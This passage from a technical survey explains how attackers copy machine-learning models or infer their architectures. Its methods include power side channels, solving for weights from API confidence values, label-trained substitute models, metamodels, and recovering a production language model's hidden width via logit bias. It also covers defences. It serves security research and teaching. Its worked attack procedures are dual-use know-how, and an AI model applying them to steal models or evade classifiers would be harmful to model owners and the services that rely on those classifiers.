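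This last result has little bearing on microcontrollers because, unlike graphics processors, they don't run many calculations at once. The noise-free results are more relevant because they depend on the network and its arithmetic, not on the measuring equipment. They still don't fully apply. In *CSI NN* the attacker measures each product separately, which avoids collisions caused by adding it to a large sum. The convolutional network there also used whole-number arithmetic, which may be easier to attack, as Qaiss and colleagues suggest but did not test. The loss of variation in deep layers, however, affects every number format.

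### Linear work and exponential measurements

The claim of linear scaling holds for the number of weights to analyse, but not for the number of traces. In the simulations, VGG-11 had 18 times as many weights as the small network and needed four times as many traces. ResNet-18 had only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but at least ten times as many traces as VGG-11 needed were not enough to recover it. Depth explains the difference, because deeper layers need more traces. Within VGG-11, Qaiss and colleagues needed 500 traces to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

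Analysing each weight also takes more computation when there are more traces. The unsuccessful attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on graphics processors and cost more than $5,000. Batina and colleagues had no extra difficulty with their larger perceptron, but it had the same number of layers as the smaller one, so their comparison tested width but not depth.

The boundary test has the same limit, because it works only if the correct hypothesis gives a clearly higher correlation. Qaiss and colleagues found that the gap between the best guess and the others shrinks sharply at the layer where recovery fails. Beyond that layer, both hypotheses would probably fit badly, and the attacker could no longer tell where a layer ends. Nobody has measured this directly, since the 2026 simulations assume a known architecture. The test may also work somewhat deeper into the network than exact weight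 recovery does, because it needs only outputs close enough to correlate.

Better techniques can reduce the number of traces needed. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) combined several of these calculations to recover weights from a two-layer network on a graphics processor with fewer measurements. Qaiss and colleagues instead chose the position where the inputs varied most. Their attack on VGG-11 failed without this step, even with 40,000 traces. Neither technique helps with fully connected layers, the layers Batina and colleagues designed the boundary test for, because these use each weight only once per run.

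### Conflicting accounts of what *CSI NN* recovered

*CSI NN* describes the recovery of complete networks and gives their accuracy, but two later papers describe it as recovering less. In 2024, Horváth and colleagues cited it as an example of work that recovers the first layer and infers that recovering a whole network is feasible. Qaiss and colleagues later listed it among attacks that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small models. Batina is an author of all three papers.

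The later papers do not discuss those accuracies. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a realistic target, since Qaiss and colleagues say that no earlier attack recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth. A perceptron with four hidden layers is shallow by that standard, but its 278,800 weights are far more than a few.

*CSI NN* reports an average weight error that converges to 0.0025 for the MNIST network. Rounding every weight correctly to two decimal places would give an average error of 0.0025 and a maximum of 0.005, so the figure implies almost no wrong guesses in any layer. That is a remarkably clean result on a chip with noisy signals. The paper does not give error rates for each layer, which would show whether the attack did equally well throughout. Later experiments on similar chips repeated the recovery of first-layer weights, so that result is well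 supported. The claim that the attack recovers whole networks, including the boundaries between layers, rests on the three pairs of accuracies.

### Shuffling and masking

Batina and colleagues suggest two defences against CPA, both borrowed from encryption. Shuffling randomises the order of a neuron's multiplications in every run, which doesn't affect their sum. CPA compares the same moment in many traces, and after shuffling that moment belongs to a different weight each time. According to *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), shuffling p operations multiplies the number of measurements an attacker needs by about p², or about 40,000 for a neuron with 200 multiplications.

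The random order of the multiplications must stay secret. Earlier programs chose it with a division, and attackers could read its result from the power trace and put the multiplications back in order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* replaces the division with steps that don't reveal the order. On an unprotected Cortex-M4, CPA found a weight with a few hundred traces. With the new shuffling, it still failed with 50,000, although the traces still revealed the weight's sign. The protected network took 4% to 10% longer to run.

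Dubey and colleagues built masking into their FPGA accelerator. Masking splits each value into random parts, so that the attacker can no longer predict the signal. It has a mathematical proof of security, but the basic version protects only against attackers who examine one part at a time. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* therefore adds shuffling, which makes it harder to find and combine both parts. Masking also makes the circuit much larger. *BoMaNet* (2020) presents the first accelerator with every operation masked, which is 5.9 times the size of the unprotected circuit according to *Make Shuffling Great Again*.

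Either defence would disable the boundary test, which is a form of CPA, but the attacker could still count operations. Shuffling leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, and masking multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as two if the program splits each input into two parts. In a fully connected network, these counts can be enough to place the boundaries. For the perceptron with four layers of 200, the attacker would count 784 multiplications, one per pixel, in each of the first 200 neurons, and 200 in each of the remaining 610. A neuron with 200 multiplications must follow a layer of 200 neurons, and the attacker knows from the network's answers that the network has ten outputs. The 610 neurons must therefore be three layers of 200 and an output layer of ten.

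## Copying a model through its prediction interface

A customer of an online prediction service sees only the answers it returns and cannot take measurements from the chip. Both papers that Tian and colleagues cite as software attacks on architectures start from these answers. Tramèr and colleagues calculated a model's parameters (its weights and constants) from the confidence values it returned, and Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on the labels returned by the original.

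### Solving equations for the parameters

The simplest target is logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes and works like a single sigmoid neuron. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability p. With two features,

p = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Undoing the sigmoid gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

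The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which anyone can calculate from the confidence value p. The right side is linear in the input, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Suppose an attacker sends three inputs to a model with two features.

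| x₁ | x₂ | Confidence value | Odds | Logarithm of the odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37754 | 0.607 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81757 | 4.482 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62246 | 1.649 | 0.5 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 0.5 |

The constant is −0.5, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can make further predictions without paying for them.

Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on several public datasets and copied each one with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every test input. At the lowest price Google then allowed model owners to charge, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

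With more than two classes, the model has a set of weights for each class and the equations are no longer linear. The attacker can still solve them numerically by adjusting the copy's weights until its probabilities match those the target returned. This worked perfectly for softmax regression, the usual extension of logistic regression to several classes, with about one query per parameter.

### Neural networks with one hidden layer

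Tramèr and colleagues used the same numerical method on neural networks, but only on multilayer perceptrons with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. The network in their main example sorts people into five categories using 105 features. It has 2,225 parameters (105 × 20 + 20 × 5 weights and 20 + 5 constants). They measured how often the copy chose the same label as the original on test data and on random inputs.

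| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Every query returns five probabilities, so even 1,112 queries give more equations than there are unknowns. However, the solver can settle on wrong weights that still fit the answers well, and extra queries reduce this problem. Across all the datasets with more than two classes, agreement passed 99.9% with 5,410 queries on average.

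The attacker needs the architecture before starting, because the equations depend on it. With 30 hidden neurons instead of 20, the example would have 3,335 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the attacker believes the target is a certain type of model and looks for a copy of that type. They suggest trying each plausible value of an unknown setting and keeping the copy that agrees best with the target. They did this for one setting of another kind of classifier, but not for the number or size of a network's layers.

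One of their experiments suggests that the approach would identify a network's layers only roughly. They copied a softmax regression, which has no hidden layer, using a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. After 5,300 queries, the copy chose the same label as the original 99.5% of the time. A copy of the correct type reached 100% with 530 queries. The wrong structure did only slightly worse, even though the two candidates were very different. Networks with 20 and 25 hidden neurons would probably be much harder to tell apart.

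### The tests on BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. One of them, BigML, let owners charge other users for predictions from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf with a label and a confidence value. Most leaves have different confidence values, so an attacker can usually tell from the value which leaf an input has reached. The attacker then varies one feature at a time to narrow down where the confidence value changes, which is the threshold in one of the tests.

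The attack exactly recovered every path in a 26-leaf decision tree that rates credit risk, using 1,150 queries over about ten and a half minutes. This is the closest the paper comes to recovering an architecture, but a decision tree has no layers or neurons.

Amazon's service transformed the inputs before applying logistic regression, and its documentation only partly described how. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details and checked each guess by trying to copy the model. They worked out, for example, that Amazon used softmax regression rather than a separate two-class model for each class. Copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying another, trained on income data, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs.

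BigML replied in a blog post by atakancetinsoy, *Hype or Reality?*, that the research posed no threat to its platform. It said that owners could already download their own models and that no customer was charging others for predictions. It also called many of the results obvious, since anyone who can get enough answers from a model can train an imitation. It compared this to working out an airline's pricing by looking up enough fares.

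The point about customers is fair, since the attack matters only when someone sells predictions from a secret model. BigML's suggestion that the owner charge more per prediction in that case is weaker, because honest customers would pay the higher price too. Whatever the price, anyone who needs more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model saves money by copying it. BigML also said, without giving evidence, that it could easily detect and slow down a systematic search. It added that models made of many trees are harder to copy, which Tramèr and colleagues suspected but had not tested.

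### Removing or rounding confidence values

An obvious defence is to return less precise confidence values. In the two-feature example, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.38, 0.82 and 0.62. Solving the equations with these values yields weights of 2.01 and −1.03 and a constant of −0.49, which is still a good copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against softmax regression. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks using labels alone. Rounding gave more protection to decision trees that assign labels, because it gives different leaves the same confidence value. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely disrupted the attack on most of these trees.

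A service can also return only the label. In the example, the attacker would learn "no", "yes" and "yes", which many different weights could produce. Doubling the weights and the constant, for instance, would change the probabilities but none of the labels. The attacker can still look for inputs where the label flips, or train a copy on many labelled inputs. The table gives average results for both kinds of access.

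| Target | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% agreement | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.16% |

Removing confidence values therefore makes copying 20 to 100 times as expensive, and the copies are slightly worse. This may deter a customer who only wants to avoid fees, but it would not deter someone who wants to study a fraud detector to evade it, because 108,200 queries would have cost about $11 at Amazon's price.

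### Training a substitute on labels

Papernot and colleagues wanted to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model mislabels them but people still recognise them. Finding the right alteration normally requires the model's weights. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning those made for one model also fool another that does the same task, so the attacker can make them using a substitute model.

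To train one that recognises digits, the attacker:

1. Collects a few images of each digit.
2. Chooses an architecture for the substitute.
3. Asks the target to label the images.
4. Trains the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Makes a new version of each image by moving every pixel slightly up or down, depending on how it affects the substitute's score for the label. The attacker adds these to the collection and returns to step 3.

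The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images help the substitute learn where the target switches from one label to another. Images of random noise did not work.

Papernot and colleagues kept strictly to labels. When Amazon's service also returned probabilities, they discarded them.

Their main target was a network trained by MetaMind, an online service that disclosed neither the architecture nor the training method. The adversarial examples made with the substitute changed pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.3, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. Even a rather poor copy was good enough to produce such examples. The substitute recognised only 81.20% of ordinary digits. Another, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew themselves, recognised just 67%, but its examples still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72%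 of the time.

They then used two kinds of substitute to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. The last two columns give the share of adversarial examples that each service's model misclassified.

| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

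Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since each model got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, so a neural network with several layers had imitated a model with no hidden layers. Papernot and colleagues never found out what type of model Google used, even though they could make it misclassify altered digits almost every time.

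The attacker picks the substitute's architecture from general knowledge of the task, for example choosing a convolutional network for images. To see how much the choice matters, Papernot and colleagues trained their own target, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 200 neurons, and attacked it with nine substitutes.

| Substitute | Share of adversarial examples that fooled the target |
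|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target | 75.74% |
| Five others with convolutional layers | 61.17% to 65.95% |
| Three without convolutional layers | 43.48% to 54.45% |

They describe the architecture's influence as limited, but the substitute with the matching architecture was almost ten percentage points ahead of the next best. An attacker who had already learned the architecture through a side channel would have a real advantage, although the attack does not require that knowledge.

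Papernot and colleagues also contrast their 2,000 queries with the 108,200 that they say Tramèr and colleagues needed for the network with 2,225 parameters. That number is an average over several networks. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 queries per parameter, which would be 222,500 for this one. The two attacks also had different goals. The copies made with 100 queries per parameter agreed with their targets on over 99% of test inputs, whereas the best agreement that Papernot and colleagues report is about 89%.

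### Why a faithful copy can have different layers

Neither attack recovers a neural network's architecture, because the attacker chooses one at the start. Even if the copy's predictions agree closely with the target's, the two architectures may differ.

Two networks with different numbers of layers can give the same answer to every possible input, so no number of queries could reveal the difference. For example, any network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons can have another ReLU layer of the same size added directly after it, in which each neuron has a weight of 1 for the corresponding neuron in the old layer and 0 for all the others. The old layer's outputs are never negative, so the new layer passes them on unchanged.

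Designers have no reason to add such a layer, and some methods do infer the layers of ordinary networks from finer details of their outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for convolutional networks. Training a copy to match the target's predictions does not require those details.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested directly whether copies need the right architecture. They trained image classifiers as targets and copied them using only labels. The targets included SimpleNet (about 5 million parameters) and ResNet-34 (about 21 million). The table shows how often each copy gave the same label as its target.

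| Target | Copy | Agreement after 1,000 queries | Agreement after 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | SimpleNet | 50.39% | 90.61% |
| SimpleNet | ResNet-18 | 81.31% | 91.71% |
| SimpleNet | ResNet-34 | 80.01% | 91.95% |
| ResNet-34 | SimpleNet | 51.01% | 91.41% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 82.50% | 93.40% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | 78.74% | 93.50% |

The best copy of SimpleNet was a ResNet-34, so an attacker who tried all three architectures and chose the best match would have misidentified the target's architecture. This is partly because the ResNet copies were pretrained on another large image collection, while the SimpleNet copies were trained from scratch. But ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were both pretrained this way, and as copies of ResNet-34 they differed by only 0.1 percentage points after 45,000 queries.

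Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose an architecture that suits the available data rather than try to match the target's. They also found that copies learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, which makes more accurate models easier to copy. The ResNet-34 copy in the last row reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct labels but only 21.13% of its wrong ones.

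### Exact copies and language models

Papernot and colleagues thought that methods for calculating exact parameters would be difficult to extend to deep networks. Since 2020, cryptographers have extended them to ReLU networks with many layers, first using full numerical outputs and later using labels alone. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude and tested it on fully connected networks and the convolutional network LeNet-5.

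Deep networks are still hard to copy from labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single ReLU neuron that almost never outputs zero can block a label-only attack, because the attacker must find an input that makes the neuron output zero. Such inputs become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper. They propose a workaround that operates across layers.

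Attackers usually settle for an approximate copy of a large language model, made by training a smaller model on its written answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six such attacks. In their main tests, the target was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, and the copy started as an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most comparisons used only 1,000 queries. The attacker sees only text, without token probabilities, and does not try to match the target's architecture. The ranking of the attacks depended on whether the researchers measured the copy's abilities or its similarity to the target.

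### Defences against copying

The same benchmark covers ten defences. Some try to recognise an attack from the incoming queries. Others change the answers, either to make them less useful for training or to embed a hidden signal that will carry over to a copy. One queries a suspected copy afterwards to check whether it was derived from the original. No defence worked equally well against every attack. Attackers can paraphrase the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. This can weaken the hidden signal, but it can also make the copy worse.

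Recognising an attack from its queries is harder than BigML suggested in 2016. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look normal, so a service has to examine many together. *Let Them Steal* (2026) instead proposes a trap that exploits the attacker's need to learn as much as possible from a limited number of queries.

An attacker can make detection harder by dividing the queries among several accounts, so that no single account looks unusual. Papernot and colleagues warned earlier about users working together in this way, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through multiple accounts as a current threat to language models.

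## Inferring the architecture from a model's answers

An attacker who trains a substitute model or solves equations for the target's weights has to choose an architecture first. Other researchers have tried to work out the target's architecture from its answers. Some of their methods make a statistical guess from a hundred answers, while others calculate structural facts exactly but need thousands to millions of queries.

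### Predicting layers from a hundred answers

Two networks that recognise digits equally well still differ in how confident they are about each image. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences to train a metamodel, a classifier that takes a network's answers and predicts how the network is built. This resembles profiling in side-channel attacks, but uses answers instead of traces.

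Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which took 40 days on a graphics processor. Every network had two to four convolutional layers, two to four fully connected layers and an output layer, but the networks varied in filter size, activation function, pooling and training method. They discarded networks with less than 98% accuracy and added ensembles, in which several networks answer together. They then trained the metamodel on 5,000 of the resulting models and tested it on 1,000 others.

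In the basic version, the attacker sends 100 ordinary digit images. Each answer contains ten probabilities, so the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers. In the stronger version, the attacker also adjusts the 100 images during the metamodel's training to make the answers more revealing. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the attributes that Oh and colleagues count as architecture.

| Attribute | Options | Random guessing | Ordinary images, label only | Ordinary images, probabilities | Adjusted images, probabilities |
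|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 4 | 25.0% | 31.2% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Max pooling | 2 | 50.0% | 58.8% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Filter size | 2 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 84.6% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 33.3% | 33.7% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Number of parameters | 8 | 12.5% | 19.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Dropout | 2 | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
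| Ensemble | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% |

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is not part of the architecture as defined here. The first five attributes allow 144 combinations. If errors were independent, the stronger metamodel would get all five right about 55% of the time, which is far better than guessing but too unreliable for an attacker who needs the true layers. The metamodel also doesn't predict how many filters or neurons each layer has. Knowing the total number of parameters would narrow these down, but the metamodel identified even the rough size of that total less than half the time.

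When the model returns only its most likely digit instead of probabilities, the basic version is barely better than guessing. Its accuracy averaged 39.5% across the 12 attributes tested, which include training settings, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. The networks are all at least 98% accurate, so they nearly always agree on the most likely digit. Accuracy rose to 54.4% with the least likely digit, but an ordinary service would not return that. Oh and colleagues' claim that 100 single labels reveal a great deal therefore holds mainly for the least likely digit.

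A single label can reveal more about the architecture if the input image is designed for that purpose. Oh and colleagues made an image that digit classifiers tend to label "1" if they have max pooling and "0" if they don't, and the label was correct for 94.8% of classifiers. Similar images revealed the filter size in 88.5% of cases, but the number of convolutional layers in only 54.5%. These images don't look like digits, so a service that checks its inputs might detect them.

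### Targets unlike the practice networks

A real target may differ from every network the attacker has trained. To measure the effect of such differences, Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. The stronger version kept 80.7% of its advantage over random guessing, and the basic version kept 77.1%. Changing the training algorithm and batch size reduced these figures to 70.0% and 64.2%.

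The result for deeper networks is weaker than it looks because the score leaves out the layer counts. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three layers cannot predict four, so it would get the depth of every such target wrong. In the test, it could still predict other attributes, such as the activation function.

*DREAM* (2023) criticises the method for requiring practice networks trained on the target's own training data, which attackers rarely have. Oh and colleagues did test networks trained on different quarters of MNIST, and the stronger metamodel kept 89.3% of its advantage, but all the images were handwritten digits. *DREAM* trains the metamodel to ignore differences between kinds of data, so that practice networks trained on one kind can help identify a target trained on another. The later version, *DREAM* (2024), still relies on data that shares some labels with the target's.

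Training thousands of large image classifiers would have taken too much computation, so Oh and colleagues used 19 publicly available ones from five families, including VGG and ResNet. They held back one network from each family, trained the metamodel on the rest, and used it to predict the families of the held-back networks. It was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker would learn that a product uses some version of ResNet, but not how many layers it has. Xiang and colleagues similarly identified a network's family from a Raspberry Pi's power use.

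Knowing the target's architecture family made adversarial examples only slightly more effective. Examples made for several families at once fooled the target 82.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% for those made for the predicted family. With full knowledge of the target, the rate was 100%.

### Hyperparameters that belong to training

Four of Oh and colleagues' 12 attributes are training settings, such as the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before it updates its weights. Machine-learning researchers use "hyperparameters" for both training settings and architectural ones, so a paper about stealing hyperparameters may not cover layers at all.

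Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, look for a number λ that controls how strongly training discourages large weights. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × penalty for large weights

The slope of this sum is zero at its minimum, so an attacker who knows the training data and the finished weights can solve for λ. Suppose a model predicts wx from x and was trained on two examples, an output of 3 for input 1 and an output of 6 for input 2. Training minimises (3 − w)² + (6 − 2w)² + λw², and setting the slope to zero gives w × (5 + λ) = 15. If the finished weight is 2.5, λ must be 1.

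Wang and Gong estimated λ with relative errors below 0.01% for several kinds of regression. Their attack lets a customer of a training service find λ cheaply on a small sample of the data, then use it to train on the full set. They left network architecture to future work, so their results don't show whether an attacker can recover layers.

### The width of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the layers before the last produce a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The length of the list, called the hidden width, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

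Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an attacker can use this difference to find the model's width. For example, a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens might have a last layer that turns the hidden state (a, b) into token scores of a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The attacker sees the scores but not the hidden states.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
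|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The scores for C are twice the scores for A, plus the scores for B. The scores for D are the scores for B minus the scores for A. Every new prompt the attacker tries will also give a row that is a combination of the first two. The number of independent rows, called the rank of the matrix, is two, and so is the model's width. A model with a width of three would normally produce a third independent row.

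In practice, rounding makes every row slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had scores for slightly more than 2,048 prompts. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

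Commercial services did not return scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (a feature called logit bias). Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with the token that was normally most likely. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get every token's score relative to that one. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models.

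| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

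OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. This is unusually strong evidence because the attackers did not know the structure of these commercial models beforehand, and the models' owner checked the results.

However, the attack recovers only one detail of the architecture, its width. Width often correlates with a model's total size but doesn't give the number of layers. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last layer's weights for ada and babbage, though only up to an unknown linear transformation, and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

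After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack impossible or more expensive. The paper discusses forbidding customers from using logit bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, which would raise the attack's cost about tenfold. Hiding the log-probabilities is not enough, because an attacker with logit bias can adjust a token's score until that token becomes the most likely, then infer the original score from the adjustment. A provider could also disguise the model's width by adding dimensions filled with random noise, as Carlini and colleagues did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

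### Critical points in ReLU networks

The cryptographers' attacks that calculate all of a network's weights from its answers rely on ReLU. A ReLU network's output changes linearly with its input, except for a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. An input that makes a neuron's sum exactly zero is called a critical point of that neuron.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

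output = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5)

When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, the first neuron's sum is zero and the second neuron is on. The attacker measures how steeply the output rises with each input, just before and just after the first neuron switches on.

| Input | Slope with the neuron off | Slope with the neuron on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| x₂ | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The second neuron contributes equally to both slopes, so it cancels out of the change. The changes are in the ratio 2 to 1, as are the first neuron's weights. The exact size of the weights doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and constant and halving the weight applied to its output leaves the network's output the same. If the attacker takes the weights as 2 and 1, the constant must be −4 to make the sum zero at this point. The attacker still has to find out on which side of the point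 the neuron is active, which takes further queries or calculation.

The attacker finds critical points by picking a line through the input space and repeatedly halving the stretches where the slope changes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered the first layer this way, removed its effect by calculation, and moved on to the next. They extracted a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003.

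The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' work must know the architecture, be able to choose any input and see the network's full numerical output. Knowing the architecture tells the attacker how many neurons to look for in each layer and when the layer is complete. Carlini and colleagues noted that a few standard architectures account for most deployed networks. They thought future work could relax the requirement to know the architecture, but most later attacks kept it.

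### How bends reveal the order of the layers

The critical points can also reveal the layers. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) studied the boundary that each neuron's critical points form in the space of inputs. For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary is a straight line if the network has two inputs, or a flat surface if it has more. For a neuron in a later layer, the boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

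Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), whose boundaries are the two axes. A neuron in the second layer adds these outputs and subtracts 1. Where both inputs are positive, its boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs zero, so the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Similarly, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative. The boundary therefore bends at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it meets the axes.

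An attacker can therefore count the unbent boundaries to find the number of neurons in the first layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. Rolnick and Körding proved that these boundaries determine the architecture of almost every fully connected ReLU network in which the boundaries of connected neurons cross and each neuron's switching affects the output. Exceptions include networks with exactly chosen weights, such as one with an added layer that passes its input on unchanged.

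Their experiments were narrower than the proof. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had ten neurons. In the first-layer tests, they stopped the search once it had found the desired number of neurons, so those tests did not show that an attacker without that number would know when to stop. Carlini and colleagues report that the method failed in ten attempts on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, even with about 34 million queries, whereas their own attack, which assumes a known architecture, needed about 140,000.

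The method is harder to apply to convolutional networks because it treats every position of a filter as a separate neuron, which gives a very large number of neurons on images of ordinary size. It does not apply to networks with pooling layers, which create kinks of their own.

### Recovering convolutional layers

Liu and colleagues overcame both difficulties in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Existing attacks on convolutional networks start by finding critical points and calculating a list of weights from each. A convolutional neuron receives only a small patch of the layer's input, so its weights for the rest of the input are zero. Liu and colleagues realised that the positions of the non-zero weights therefore reveal the architecture.

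For each layer, the attacker arranges the weights in the same grid as the layer's input and works out the following:

1. **Layer type.** Non-zero weights confined to part of the grid mean that the layer is convolutional. In a fully connected layer they fill the whole grid.
2. **Filter size.** A solid 5 × 5 block of non-zero weights comes from a 5 × 5 filter.
3. **Stride.** The blocks start at positions that differ by multiples of the stride, so the smallest difference gives the stride if the attacker has enough points.
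4. **Padding.** If the filter reaches over the edge of the input, some blocks are cut off there.
5. **Number of filters.** Blocks from the same filter contain the same weights, apart from an overall factor. The attacker groups matching blocks and counts the groups.
6. **Pooling.** Max pooling creates a kink wherever two values tie for the largest in a window. The list of weights then contains two overlapping blocks, and the distance between them depends on the window size. Average pooling leaves repeated values in the weights calculated for the next layer.

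The maximum distance between the two overlapping blocks gives the size of the pooling window. For example, if the convolution has a stride of 2 and the blocks are at most four positions apart, they are at most two filter steps apart, so the pooling window covers three neighbouring values along each dimension.

Liu and colleagues built a small network with a different combination of settings in each convolutional layer and trained it on MNIST.

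| Layer | Filters | Stride | Padding | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 3 × 3 | 1 | Yes | None |
| 2 | 2 of 5 × 5 | 1 | Yes | Average, 2 × 2, stride 2 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 × 3 | 2 | No | Maximum, 3 × 3, stride 2 |

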